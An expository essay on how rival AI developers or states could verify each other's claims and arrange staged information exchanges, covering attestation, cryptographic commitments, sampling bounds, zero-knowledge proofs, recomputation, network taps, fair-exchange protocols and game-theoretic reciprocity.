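An inspector can't tell what a model can do by looking at the chips. If A claims that its unreleased model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, B could ask an outside evaluator to test the model and report only whether it passed. Organisations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute already test models for developers. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how companies develop their models.

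The evaluator may also have secrets to protect. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model to pass, and some questions may contain classified information. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined discussed ways to run a test without the developer handing over its model or the evaluator handing over its questions. For rival states, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard together. It would run sensitive computations without showing either side the other's data. Both sides would have to trust the data centre instead of a third party, which may suit the United States and China better, since few organisations would be acceptable to both.

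A developer could still submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Some chips can already help with this. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes platform attestation, in which a chip proves to outsiders that it is, for example, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Confidential computing also proves which code is running in a protected part of the chip.

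Attestation requires the receiver to trust the manufacturer, though, including how it manages its encryption keys. China would have good reason not to rely on Nvidia's keys, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's. Two American companies that both buy from Nvidia could use attestation much sooner. According to the workshop account, current versions give limited protection against skilled physical attacks and are usually impractical for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

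### Committing to a record before revealing it

A cryptographic commitment lets a sender fix the contents of a file now and reveal them later. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a fingerprint 64 characters long. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its fingerprint or to find two files with the same fingerprint.

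A could commit to the log of a training run as follows:

1. Each day, A records which chips it used, the version of its code, the training data, and a fingerprint of the model as it stood that evening.
2. When the run ends, A adds a long, secret random number to the log.
3. A computes the hash of the whole file and sends B the 64 characters. B notes the date.
4. A year later, when the log has lost most of its competitive value, A sends B the file, including the random number.
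5. B computes the hash for itself. If the result matches the 64 characters, A has not changed the log since that date.

The random number prevents guessing. If A hashed only a chip count below one million, B could hash every number up to a million within seconds and see which one matched.

A can also reveal one day and keep the rest secret. It hashes each day's entry separately, with its own random number. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. For a run of 128 days, A can reveal day 47 by sending that day's entry, its random number and seven other fingerprints. B can confirm that the entry belongs to the log without seeing the other 127.

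A commitment does not prove that the log is true, because A could have written a false one. But A would have to choose its lie before knowing what B will ask, what satellites will photograph or what a former employee will say. To test the log, an inspector can take the model as it stood on the evening of day 46, repeat the training recorded for day 47, and check whether the result matches the model A had at the end of that day. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater might design code and data to pass such a partial repeat, and list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

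Commitments suit a staged exchange because a sender can prove later that it was honest at a time when honesty would have hurt it. But until A opens the file, B has only 64 meaningless characters. B should not count a commitment as equal to a real disclosure, at least until A has opened a few earlier commitments on time.

### How many records to check

A large data centre produces far more records than anyone could check, but a random sample can limit how much it hides. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules, a single random check misses the violations with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all miss them with probability

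(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fraction *p* of the records break the rules, the chance that *n* random checks find none of them falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* checks find nothing wrong, the receiver can be 95 percent confident that less than 3/*n* of the records break the rules. With 300 checks, the bound is 1 percent. The total number of records makes no difference, so a site with a billion needs no more checks than one with a million.

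At a very large site, a bound of 1 percent still leaves room for a lot of hidden computing. The table applies the bound to a site with 100,000 H100s, assuming that every record represents the same amount of computing. The last column uses the estimates by Scher and colleagues to show how long the hidden share would take to perform 10²⁴ calculations, the limit on training in their scenario.

| Checks with no failures | Most that could break the rules, with 95% confidence | Equivalent number of chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
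|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 12 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 4 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | Over 3 years |

For this purpose 300 checks would be far too few, and 30,000 would probably be enough. Automated checks could reach that number. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use the same formula and get a similar figure, with 3,200 checks having a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1 percent of its records.

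The bound holds only if the receiver picks the records at random after the sender has committed to all of them, and if every check detects any violation in the record. If checks miss half of the violations in the records they cover, the bound doubles, and 300 clean checks rule out only violation rates of 2 percent or more. Sampling is also poor at finding rare violations. If ten records in a million break the rules, 300 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding any of them. Sampling will soon expose a rival that cheats every day, but it will probably miss a single violation, even one made when cheating matters most.

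Sampling also misses anything that never enters the declared pool. Ten thousand clean checks would put an upper limit of 0.03 percent on violations in the declared traffic, but they cannot detect a secret data centre. Even if governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the missing 1.5 percent would be fifty times that limit. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. That search must rely mostly on satellites, chip records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

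### Proving a fact without showing the object

Nuclear inspectors face an extreme form of the same problem. They would want to confirm that a warhead is real before a state dismantles it under a treaty, but the state cannot let them learn how it works. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a solution in Nature. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

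In one example, a host has two cups and claims that they hold the same number of marbles, up to 100, but won't disclose the number. The host prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the secret number. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If the host is honest, both buckets hold 100, and the inspector has learned nothing about the number in the cups. If the cups differ, the host can pass only by guessing the inspector's choice, so the inspector catches a cheat at least half the time in each round. After five rounds, a cheat has at most about a 3 percent chance of going undetected.

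In the nuclear version, the cups correspond to a warhead known to be genuine and the one the host has submitted. Neutrons pass through each object into a bank of detectors. As with the buckets, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the opposite of the pattern it expects, and the inspector chooses which bank goes with which object. If the objects match, every detector ends at the same total, apart from random variation, and the picture is blank. If they differ, the picture shows the difference and may expose part of the design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. The detectors can count bubbles in a liquid, so they need no electronics that either side could tamper with.

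The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe, Glaser, Goldston and a colleague tested the principle on arrangements of metal cubes. The method proves only that two objects match, so the inspectors still need one warhead they trust to be genuine, perhaps chosen at random from a deployed missile.

A zero-knowledge proof for AI could show that an answer came from a model with a particular fingerprint, without revealing the weights. Combined with a commitment, this would let A prove that it is running the model that an evaluator tested. The obstacle is speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra work at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. At the May workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how researchers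 had made the proofs faster over two years. Real-time proofs for frontier models now look plausible in the coming years.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a sampling method that needs less computation. The operator commits to every intermediate step of a computation, then reveals only a few of them, along random paths from the answer back to the question. They also describe a version for two competing operators that give different answers. A referee determines who is right by repeatedly narrowing down where the two computations diverge. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length, so even a very long computation needs few rounds.

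### Repeating the computation

A more direct check is to run a sampled computation again and compare the results. They may not match exactly, because AI chips round off their sums, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can come out slightly different from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles together (the batch size). If an inspector accepts results that nearly match, a cheater can hide messages in the small differences or do unreported work.

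In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that the differences mostly have known causes. Repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit when the chip type, software, model's number format and batch size were all fixed, even across different physical chips of the same type. The exceptions were some models compressed to whole-number formats, where one piece of software added results in whatever order they arrived. Switching to different software solved this for the model Cankaya examined.

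The batch size is the only information the inspector needs that changes as the system runs, and recording it takes one extra number for each pass through the model. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It reproduced a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small model with four billion parameters. An inspector could therefore check work done on an Nvidia chip without owning one, but Cankaya's tests did not cover Huawei's chips.

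A statistical method tolerates small differences and checks whether they are larger than expected. According to *DiFR* (2025), comparing only the model's output reliably detects a wrongly configured system from a batch of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A version that also compares the model's internal values can detect some subtle changes from a single token. These methods should be enough to show that a company is serving a cheaper, compressed version of the model it promised, but exact repetition is safer against a state that looks for small gaps to exploit.

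All these results concern inference, the use of a finished model. Training is harder to repeat because thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and there may be long stretches of work between saved versions of the model. Repeating one stretch could occupy much of the data centre.

### Network taps and the optical boundary

Repetition checks only the records that an operator supplies, so the receiver also needs to know that none are missing. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that operators could add taps to any existing AI data centre, on its external lines or inside the building. This is a major advantage over new chip features, which would take years to reach most data centres.

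Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a site over its outside lines. The inspector receives only the hashes, but can later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the data behind it for checking in a secure facility. An operator might try to smuggle information past the hashes by varying the timing of its packets or using spare fields in their headers, so the device evens out the timing and rewrites those fields. The design is meant to work for sites with 100,000 chips or more. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months to build.

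A tap on the outside lines makes it hard to smuggle out the results of a secret computation without leaving evidence, but only if guards or cameras ensure that nobody adds another cable, installs a transmitter or carries out a disk. It does not stop the computation itself. The design also leaves some gaps, such as messages hidden in the wording of users' requests.

The tap would contain chips, and neither side would want to trust the other's. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues cite a survey of chip inspection methods, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the two sides' electronics separate, so that both sides need to trust only simple physical parts that they can both inspect, such as glass splitters that divide a beam of light between two fibres.

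With this optical boundary, a splitter sends one copy of the data centre's traffic to the inspector's device, which computes the hashes. Because this device receives sensitive data, its only line out runs through another splitter, where the operator compares every hash with its own calculation. When the inspector picks a record to check, the operator brings the inputs and the model weights into a sealed on-site room. Computers belonging to both sides repeat the computation there, and only a verdict in an agreed format leaves the room.

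The verdict itself can leak a little information. A dishonest inspector's computer could report false faults as a code, leaking one bit each time, so the two sides need to agree on how many faults are normal.

### What rivals could check in late 2026

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources for a shared goal, and agreements to share knowledge of AI risks if the sender could accept the risk that the receiver might misuse the knowledge. In their view, states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even then. This is fairly good news for the early steps of a staged exchange, which mostly involve sharing knowledge.

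The two main studies differ somewhat on the technical tools. Harack and colleagues thought focused work might produce and deploy devices outside the chips, such as taps, in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues expected a determined state could get around both these devices and features built into chips until research had progressed substantially, so they recommended combining layers. Three independent layers, each with an even chance of catching a violation, would together catch it about 88 percent of the time. The gain shrinks if one tactic defeats several layers. For example, a state that can intimidate its engineers can both silence whistleblowers and prepare its staff for interviews.

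Two groups are now moving from designs to working systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with the *DiFR* method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It gives no results yet.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a startup, is adding checks to two servers with eight H100 chips each, to verify where the chips are, how their operator uses them and which model they have loaded. One target is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. The institute will try to defeat the system with faked power readings, hidden network routes, physical tampering and other attacks. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and the results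 will be public even if the system fails. This should produce better evidence than a demonstration by Lucid itself, but Lucid had not reported any results at the time of writing. It calls its system "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and nobody has worked out how to scale from 16 chips to 100,000.

Lucid also summarises a progress review by Amodo, which found that methods for recomputation had advanced well but that work on securing the servers, installing taps reliably and protecting sites had fallen behind. Nobody had begun attacking recomputation systems to find their weaknesses. In a December blog post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, thinks that with current tools a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better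 tools would allow the data centres to start up again.

For a staged exchange, the available checks depend on the claim:

| The sender's claim | Checks available in late 2026 | What the receiver still could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| A shared safety test has this fault | Run the inputs | Whether the sender knows of worse faults |
| These are our large data centres | Satellite images, power supply, visits | Whether smaller sites exist, and what the chips compute |
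| This is the log of an old training run | A commitment made at the time, and a repeat of sampled parts | Whether there were other runs |
| This is the model that the evaluator tested | Attestation by the chip, and recomputation on a small scale | Whether someone tampered with the hardware, and what other models exist |
| Our data centres did nothing else | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Most of what matters |

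Rivals can already check the first two claims well enough to begin exchanging information. A treaty limiting AI development would need a way to check the last one, but if the two sides wait for that technology before starting any exchange, they will lose years in which they could develop it together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could pursue research on verification that both would trust. In a modest first project, each side might put its taps on a few dozen of the other's chips while those chips run work that neither side minds exposing. Each side would then try to cheat and show the other how it did it.

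## Arranging the exchange so that neither side is left unpaid

A can verify B's disclosure only after B has sent it. If A sends its disclosure first and B then sends nothing, A has nothing to check. The two sides therefore also need to decide who releases what, in which order, and what each keeps back in the meantime.

### Why information is hard to trade

Information is hard to price, besides being impossible to take back. Hörner and Skrzypacz write in *Selling Information* that a seller cannot credibly convey what information is worth without disclosing it. A could describe its method in general terms, for example by saying it cuts the cost of a training run by a fifth, but B has little reason to believe this without evidence. If B does believe it, A has already given something away, because B now knows that a saving of that size is possible.

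Within the exchange, a side can punish cheating only by withholding its next piece of information, so it is protected only while it still has something the other side wants.

### Four arrangements

Two rivals can order their disclosures in four main ways:

| Arrangement | Main risk | Fits best when |
|---|---|---|
| One side opens unilaterally | The opener gets no answer | The opener benefits even without an answer, or loses little |
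| The sides alternate | Whoever disclosed last gets no answer | Both have many small items and expect to continue |
| Both release at once | One side holds back at the last moment | Both items are files that the receiver can recognise as genuine |
| A third party holds both items | The third party leaks or takes sides | The items are valuable and hard to divide, and both sides trust someone |

A unilateral opening, as in GRIT, can get an exchange started when neither side will agree to go first. It works well for reporting a fault in a shared safety test, because A benefits whether or not B replies. It is a poor way to release a training method, since that helps B and gives A nothing unless B responds.

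Taking turns limits the possible loss to the latest disclosure. But if the two sides trade one item for one item, the side that started is always the one waiting for an answer. *Quid pro quo* (Blume and Park, 2022) describes a pattern that lets two equally informed rivals share this risk. One side opens with a single item, and then they take turns disclosing two, so each side is alternately one item ahead and one behind. They can exchange ten items each in 11 messages instead of 20.

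Even if both sides agree to release their items at once, either can delay its message until the other's arrives. Cryptographic commitments stop a side from changing its disclosure after it has seen the other's, but it can still refuse to reveal its own.

A third party can make the exchange fair by checking both items and releasing them together. Schunter (2000), in *Optimistic Fair Exchange*, defines an exchange as fair if a participant reveals its item only if it receives the expected item in return, and states that doing this efficiently requires a third party. But the rivals may not agree on a third party, and one that holds secrets from both is an obvious target for spies.

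### Releasing a secret bit by bit

Cryptographers have looked for ways to manage without a third party since the early 1980s. They were mostly thinking of two strangers signing a contract over a computer network, neither of whom wants to be the only one bound by it. Blum (1983), in *How to Exchange (Secret) Keys*, and Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, independently developed similar methods. Blum's method relied on particular assumptions about numbers, while the other relied only on more general assumptions about secure encryption.

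The two sides can release their secrets gradually. Suppose A and B have sent each other encrypted files, and each file has an 8-bit key, a string of eight 0s and 1s. There are 2⁸, or 256, possible keys. A and B take turns revealing one bit, starting with A. Each bit halves the number of keys the receiver would have to try.

| B stops after A has revealed | Most keys B must try | Most keys A must try |
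|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 128 | 256 |
| 4 bits | 16 | 32 |
| 7 bits | 2 | 4 |
| 8 bits | 1 | 2 |

Whenever B stops, A needs at most twice as much work to open B's file as B needs to open A's. A real key would be much longer, so that neither side could find the other's by trial and error at the start. Near the end, both could finish the search quickly. B therefore gains little by stopping at any point.

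B could still cheat by sending false bits. To prevent this, Even and colleagues have each side create many pairs of secret keys and declare that anyone who knows both keys of any one pair holds that side's signature. Each side first receives one key from each of the other's pairs, and the sender cannot tell which. The two sides then reveal all their keys bit by bit. To keep A from completing a pair, B must falsify a key in every pair, and A will notice if it already holds one of the falsified keys. B therefore has to guess which key A lacks in each pair. With 20 pairs, the chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

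The method assumes that both sides have roughly the same computing power, which Even and colleagues call the "Equal Resources Assumption". Suppose the keys have 60 bits and A can test a billion keys a second, but B has 1,000 times as many computers. If B stops after A reveals one bit, B can try all the remaining possibilities for A's key in less than a week, whereas A would need up to 37 years to find B's.

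If both sides knew about this gap, B could reveal its first ten bits before A began, which would cut A's search by a factor of 1,024. But each side would then gain by understating its computing power. Frontier developers and states already have reasons to hide how many chips they own, so this correction would be hard to agree on.

Boneh and Naor offer a better remedy in *Timed Commitments*. They lock the secret behind a long series of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers barely help. The series can have from about a billion to about a quadrillion steps, depending on whether the delay should be hours or days. The sender also proves at the start that the calculations will reveal the promised secret, so the receiver can be sure without doing them. If one side then quits, both need about the same time to finish, even if one has far more machines.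 *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation* (2003) combines such a lock with gradual release of the key.

All these methods need a secret that the receiver can recognise as genuine on receiving it. A digital signature meets this condition because anyone can check it, but a file of research results may not. B can send A exactly the file it promised, with the right key, and A might still find that the method inside doesn't work or is one A already knew. Cryptography can ensure that both files arrive, but the two sides still have to judge whether the contents are worth the same.

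### Cleve's limit on fairness

Two rivals might want to toss a coin by exchanging messages, to decide who discloses first or which records an inspector will check. Neither should be able to influence the result, but Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no two-party protocol can fully prevent this.

In his argument, each side always has a fallback result that it would announce if the other stopped responding. The two fallback results are independent before the first message and are supposed to match after the last, so at least one message must bring them closer together. A side can work out its own result just before sending such a message, then quit unless it likes the result.

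For a protocol with *r* rounds in which honest parties always agree, Cleve's proof implies that one side can shift the probability of some result by at least

1/(8*r* + 2).

With 10 rounds, a cheater can raise a 50 percent chance to at least 51.2 percent. With 100 rounds, the guaranteed advantage is about 0.1 percentage points. Adding rounds can reduce the advantage but can't eliminate it.

Cleve notes that weaker security is enough for many purposes, including the exchange of secrets. A small advantage would hardly matter when two companies trade test results, but it could matter more when a single outcome is worth a great deal. The rivals would then have good reason to look for a third party. Gradual release also requires many rounds. Boneh and Naor proved that the number of rounds must grow in proportion to how hard the signature is to forge if the unfairness in signing a contract is to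 stay within a fixed bound.

### A referee who acts only in a dispute

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, found a compromise in which the third party does nothing unless someone cheats or a computer crashes. An exchange of this type could work as follows:

1. A encrypts its item so that only the referee can open it. A sends this to B with a proof that it contains the agreed item, and B does the same for A.
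2. Both sides check the proofs.
3. A sends its item to B directly, and B should reply with its own.
4. If B does not reply, A gives the referee its own item and B's encrypted one. The referee opens B's item for A and makes sure that B has A's.

If both sides are honest, the referee never sees either item. This makes a referee easier for rivals to accept than a third party that handles every disclosure. But they still have to trust the referee not to help one side open the other's item early.

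Asokan's thesis, *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, distinguishes strong fairness, which protects both sides during the exchange, from weak fairness, which leaves the victim with evidence for a later dispute. Two rival governments need strong fairness much more than two companies do, because companies can use that evidence in court, while governments usually have no court that could force the other side to compensate them.

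Strong fairness is possible when the referee can provide the missing item. It can provide a file that B has deposited in encrypted form, but it cannot provide a visit to B's data centre or force B to delay a training run. Promises of access and restraint therefore need to be divided into small steps, even with an excellent referee for the files.

### Why competitors talk to each other

Economists have studied why competitors would share information. *Quid pro quo* models a hard case, in which one side loses whenever the other learns the truth. For example, two journalists at rival newspapers are trying to find out which factory polluted a river. Each has narrowed the suspects to two factories, and both know that only the guilty one is on both lists. A journalist who publishes a false accusation would suffer badly, so neither will guess.

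One of the two journalists can still gain by naming one of the two factories on their list. If that factory is also on the other journalist's list, the other publishes and gets the scoop. If the other publishes nothing, the first can infer that the remaining factory is guilty and publish that. Each has an even chance of getting the scoop. If a scoop is worth 3 and being beaten is worth -1, each expects to gain 1, ignoring any loss from delay, whereas both would get nothing by staying silent. So a journalist can learn from the other's failure to react, and the final disclosure can be worth making even though nobody will answer it.

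If one journalist has three suspects and the other has two, the less informed journalist can start by naming one of the three. If that doesn't give the other journalist the answer, they name one of their two in return. The less informed journalist gets the scoop only one time in three. With the same payoffs, that journalist expects to gain 1/3, but would expect to lose 1/6 if a scoop were worth only 1.5. Blume and Park show that an exchange can always continue until someone finds the truth if the gain from winning the scoop is at least twice the loss from losing it. Advances in capability may not meet that condition when two governments each consider the other's success a disaster.

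A promise to reciprocate alone would not remove the need for small steps here, because the receiver could act on the information before returning any. Blume and Park point out that both sides would also have to promise not to act until both had disclosed. Two AI companies could agree not to use each other's findings in a training run until both had received the findings they were promised. They would then need a way to check each other's runs.

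Conversation is easier to sustain when each idea makes the next one possible. Blume and Park cite an earlier model of this kind, in which B can improve on A's idea only if A describes it honestly. Let *p* be the chance that the listener comes up with a further idea, *b* the value of each idea compared with the one before, and *θ* the share of customers for whom the two companies compete. They can keep sharing honestly if

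*pb* ≥ *θ*.

If *p* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.9, the two can keep talking as long as they compete for no more than 72 percent of their customers. If B's next idea did not depend on A's honesty, A would do better to lie, because B would discover the lie only after the conversation ended.

Frontier developers compete for many of the same customers, so the condition is hard to meet for ideas that improve products. It is probably easier to meet for safety research, which attracts fewer customers and often builds on earlier findings. Suppose developer A reports a fault in a test, developer B repairs it, and A then looks for a fault in the repair. A false report would waste B's work, which A hopes to benefit from.

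Suspicion can end such a conversation early. Ganglmair and Tarantino (2014), in *Conversation With Secrets*, study two parties, one of whom might have a secret that would let it take more of the gains. A party with such a secret will disclose it if that keeps the other from leaving. A party without one cannot offer this reassurance, and the conversation stops. Competition makes the problem worse. If B suspects that A is about to release a much better model, A may do well to admit it early. But if A has no such model, it will have difficulty proving that.

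Hörner and Skrzypacz study a seller whose evidence would help a buyer decide whether to go ahead with a project. Once the buyer has all the evidence, it has no reason to pay. In a later version of *Selling Information*, they show under what conditions the seller does best to give some evidence away at the start and sell the rest in small pieces. The free evidence can convince the buyer that more is worth paying for. The seller still gets only part of the information's value, and would need a third party to get all of it.

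However, exchanging information in small pieces is not always best. *Achieving Cooperation under Privacy Concerns* (Dziuda and Gradwohl, 2012) models two players who reveal evidence to find out whether a joint project would be profitable, although each loses something by disclosing it. According to Blume and Park, the paper found that either gradual or immediate exchange can be optimal. Two companies that only want to know whether a joint safety project is worthwhile may therefore do better to show each other enough evidence at once than to spend months on small disclosures.

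### Disclosing only to a side committed to do the same

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) ask what rivals could achieve if they could make their promises fully visible and binding. Each side would submit a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other's device before it acts. Each device would release information only if the other was committed to reciprocate and to act as agreed. Otherwise it would release nothing and punish the other side.

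They illustrate the benefit with two countries close to war over a territory worth 1. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. Country 2 would have a 30 percent chance of winning if weak and 70 percent if strong, but Country 1 does not know which it is. A weak Country 2 would accept 0.2 of the territory, while a strong one would want 0.6. If Country 1 thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival is weak, it does better to offer 0.2 and risk war than to offer 0.6.

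A strong Country 2 could invite inspectors to prove its strength, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack. With these illustrative numbers, Country 2 would then get an offer of at most 0.6, no better than what it expects from war. So it refuses inspection, and the two countries fight even though both could have gained from a settlement. A conditional device could admit the inspectors only if Country 1 was already bound to offer, say, 0.7 and to leave the weak point alone. Both countries would then do better than in a war.

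DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. They also show how to write programs that avoid a deadlock in which each waits for the other to commit. But they say these abilities are beyond current systems, and they treat the result as an upper limit on cooperation.

Rivals could build a much simpler version in a neutral data centre. A program that both had inspected would check two files against agreed tests, then release both or neither. The data centre would be a third party, so both sides would have to trust that nobody could cut one of the outgoing lines. The program also couldn't control what people did with the information afterwards. In the war example, Country 2 needs a binding promise about missiles and troops, which no existing program could enforce.

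### When one side is ahead

Equal disclosures can differ greatly in value when one side is well ahead. Blume and Park found that the less informed side should disclose proportionally more, but an AI developer that is far behind may have little information that the leader wants.

The laggard can offer something else in return. It could offer restraint, such as a limit on its training runs, which is the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model. It could offer access, for example by letting the leader's inspectors visit its data centres. It could also trade things the leader needs, such as money, energy or equipment. Trade is easiest to measure. Restraint may be worth more to a leader that fears being overtaken, but it is much harder to verify.

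Payment should continue for as long as the disclosures do. Stafford and Trager explain that a leader cannot buy restraint with one large sum, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. A leader that handed over years of research at once would have the same problem. Releasing one month's worth of research in return for one month of verified restraint would be safer, because either side could stop when the other does.

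The two sides also have to agree how much information is worth how much restraint. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose specified milestones on a schedule. If they use a date, the two sides don't have to decide what each discovery is worth. If the leader is *L* months ahead and releases everything more than *D* months old, the laggard can gain at most *L* − *D* months. With a lead of 18 months and a delay of 12, the laggard gains up to six months and the leader keeps a lead of about 12. If the lead is shorter than the delay, the laggard learns little that it didn't already know.

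This reduces the negotiation to one number, but both sides need a rough idea of the lead. The leader could also hide its best work. Stafford and Trager think the leader would often have to keep such work out of its products to avoid detection, which would reduce its profits. This loss is a weak deterrent when a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Milestones are easier to check if each has an agreed test, though the leader may delay the test or claim it hasn't reached the milestone.

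If neither rule works, the laggard could offer a choice between two packages, such as ten inspections or a six-month limit on training. The leader would choose the one it valued more, so the laggard would not have to guess which that was. The laggard should offer only packages that it would be content to provide.

The disclosures and the restraint don't need to be worth exactly the same. Suppose a month of disclosures benefits the laggard by 12 and harms the leader by 3, while a month of restraint benefits the leader by 5 and harms the laggard by 6. The leader gains 2 overall and the laggard gains 6, so both do better by continuing. But a leader that cares mainly about staying ahead may object to the laggard's larger gain. It could then ask for stricter restraint or a longer delay before it releases its research.

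## Responding to silence, mistakes and cheating

Even a well-arranged exchange will sometimes produce a bad answer. B's reply may be late, thin (true but worth much less than what A sent), mistaken, or deliberately misleading. A should respond differently to each, but often can't tell them apart at first. If nothing arrives, B's lawyers may still be reading the file, a server may have failed, or B may have decided to leave. If A excuses every bad answer, it invites B to cheat, but it will wreck exchanges that both sides wanted if it treats them all as cheating.

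### How one misreading sets off a cycle of retaliation

Game theorists use "noise" for errors that make a cooperative act look like a refusal, or a refusal look cooperative. Tit-for-tat works badly when there is noise. Suppose A and B both follow it and have shared at every step so far. At step 3, B sends a genuine finding, but A's engineers run it on the wrong version of the test and conclude it is worthless.

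| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Shares | Shares, but A takes it for a refusal |
| 4 | Withholds, because of step 3 | Shares, because A shared at step 3 |
| 5 | Shares, because B shared at step 4 | Withholds, because A withheld at step 4 |
| 6 | Withholds, because B withheld at step 5 | Shares, because A shared at step 5 |
| 7 | Shares, because B shared at step 6 | Withholds, because A withheld at step 6 |

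This continues until someone makes another error. Nobody has cheated, and each side believes it is only responding to the other. With the standard payoffs, each side alternately loses 2*s* and gains 1.5*s*, an average loss of 0.25*s* per step, so both would do better to stop exchanging. The same cycle does much less damage in Axelrod's game, because each player still averages 2.5 points per step, compared with 3 when both cooperate.

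The next error may end the cycle or make things worse. If B mistakes A's refusal for a disclosure, both sides share again. If A mistakes another of B's disclosures for a refusal, both withhold until another error occurs.

Because each side copies the other's last move, every error reverses the moves that follow from it. Let *ε* be the chance of misreading a move, and suppose that errors in both directions are equally likely. The chance that a given side is sharing after *n* steps is then

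(1 + (1 − 2*ε*)^*n*) / 2.

With an error rate of 1 percent, this figure is 91 percent after 10 steps, 68 percent after 50 and 57 percent after 100. It approaches one half however small *ε* is, though more slowly when errors are rarer. A short exchange with few errors may therefore avoid the problem, but at an error rate of 10 percent the figure falls to 55 percent after 10 steps.

One half may also be too optimistic for exchanges of information. A side can easily mistake a real disclosure for a worthless one. It can also mistake a false answer for a disclosure, but never silence. In the long run, each side shares in a fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) of steps, where *a* is the chance of mistaking a disclosure for a refusal and *b* is the chance of the opposite mistake. If the first mistake is nine times as likely as the second, sharing falls to 10 percent of steps.

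### Generous tit-for-tat

One remedy is to forgive some refusals. Generous tit-for-tat, which the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied, always answers a disclosure with a disclosure, but also shares after a refusal with a fixed probability. That probability is the smaller of

1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*).

Here *R* is each side's payoff when both cooperate, *T* is the payoff for defecting alone, *S* is the payoff for cooperating alone, and *P* is each side's payoff when neither cooperates.

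| | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | First expression | Second expression | Chance of forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's game | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Standard payoffs | 1.5*s* | *s* | 0 | −2*s* | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The two expressions limit how forgiving A can be before B gains by cheating in a long exchange. Within the first limit, B gains nothing by withholding once and then making amends, and within the second, it gains nothing by withholding permanently. With the standard payoffs, if B always withholds, it gets 1.5*s* whenever A forgives it and nothing otherwise. If A forgives two times in three, B averages *s* per step, the same as it would get by sharing.

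This much forgiveness ends most quarrels quickly. With the standard payoffs, A retaliates for the misreading at step 3 with a probability of 1/3, B responds to any retaliation with another 1/3 of the time, and so on. One error therefore leads to half a retaliation on average, compared with two under Axelrod's payoffs. If both sides are this generous and misread 1 percent of moves, each shares about 99.5 percent of the time in the long run with the standard payoffs, and about 98 percent with Axelrod's.

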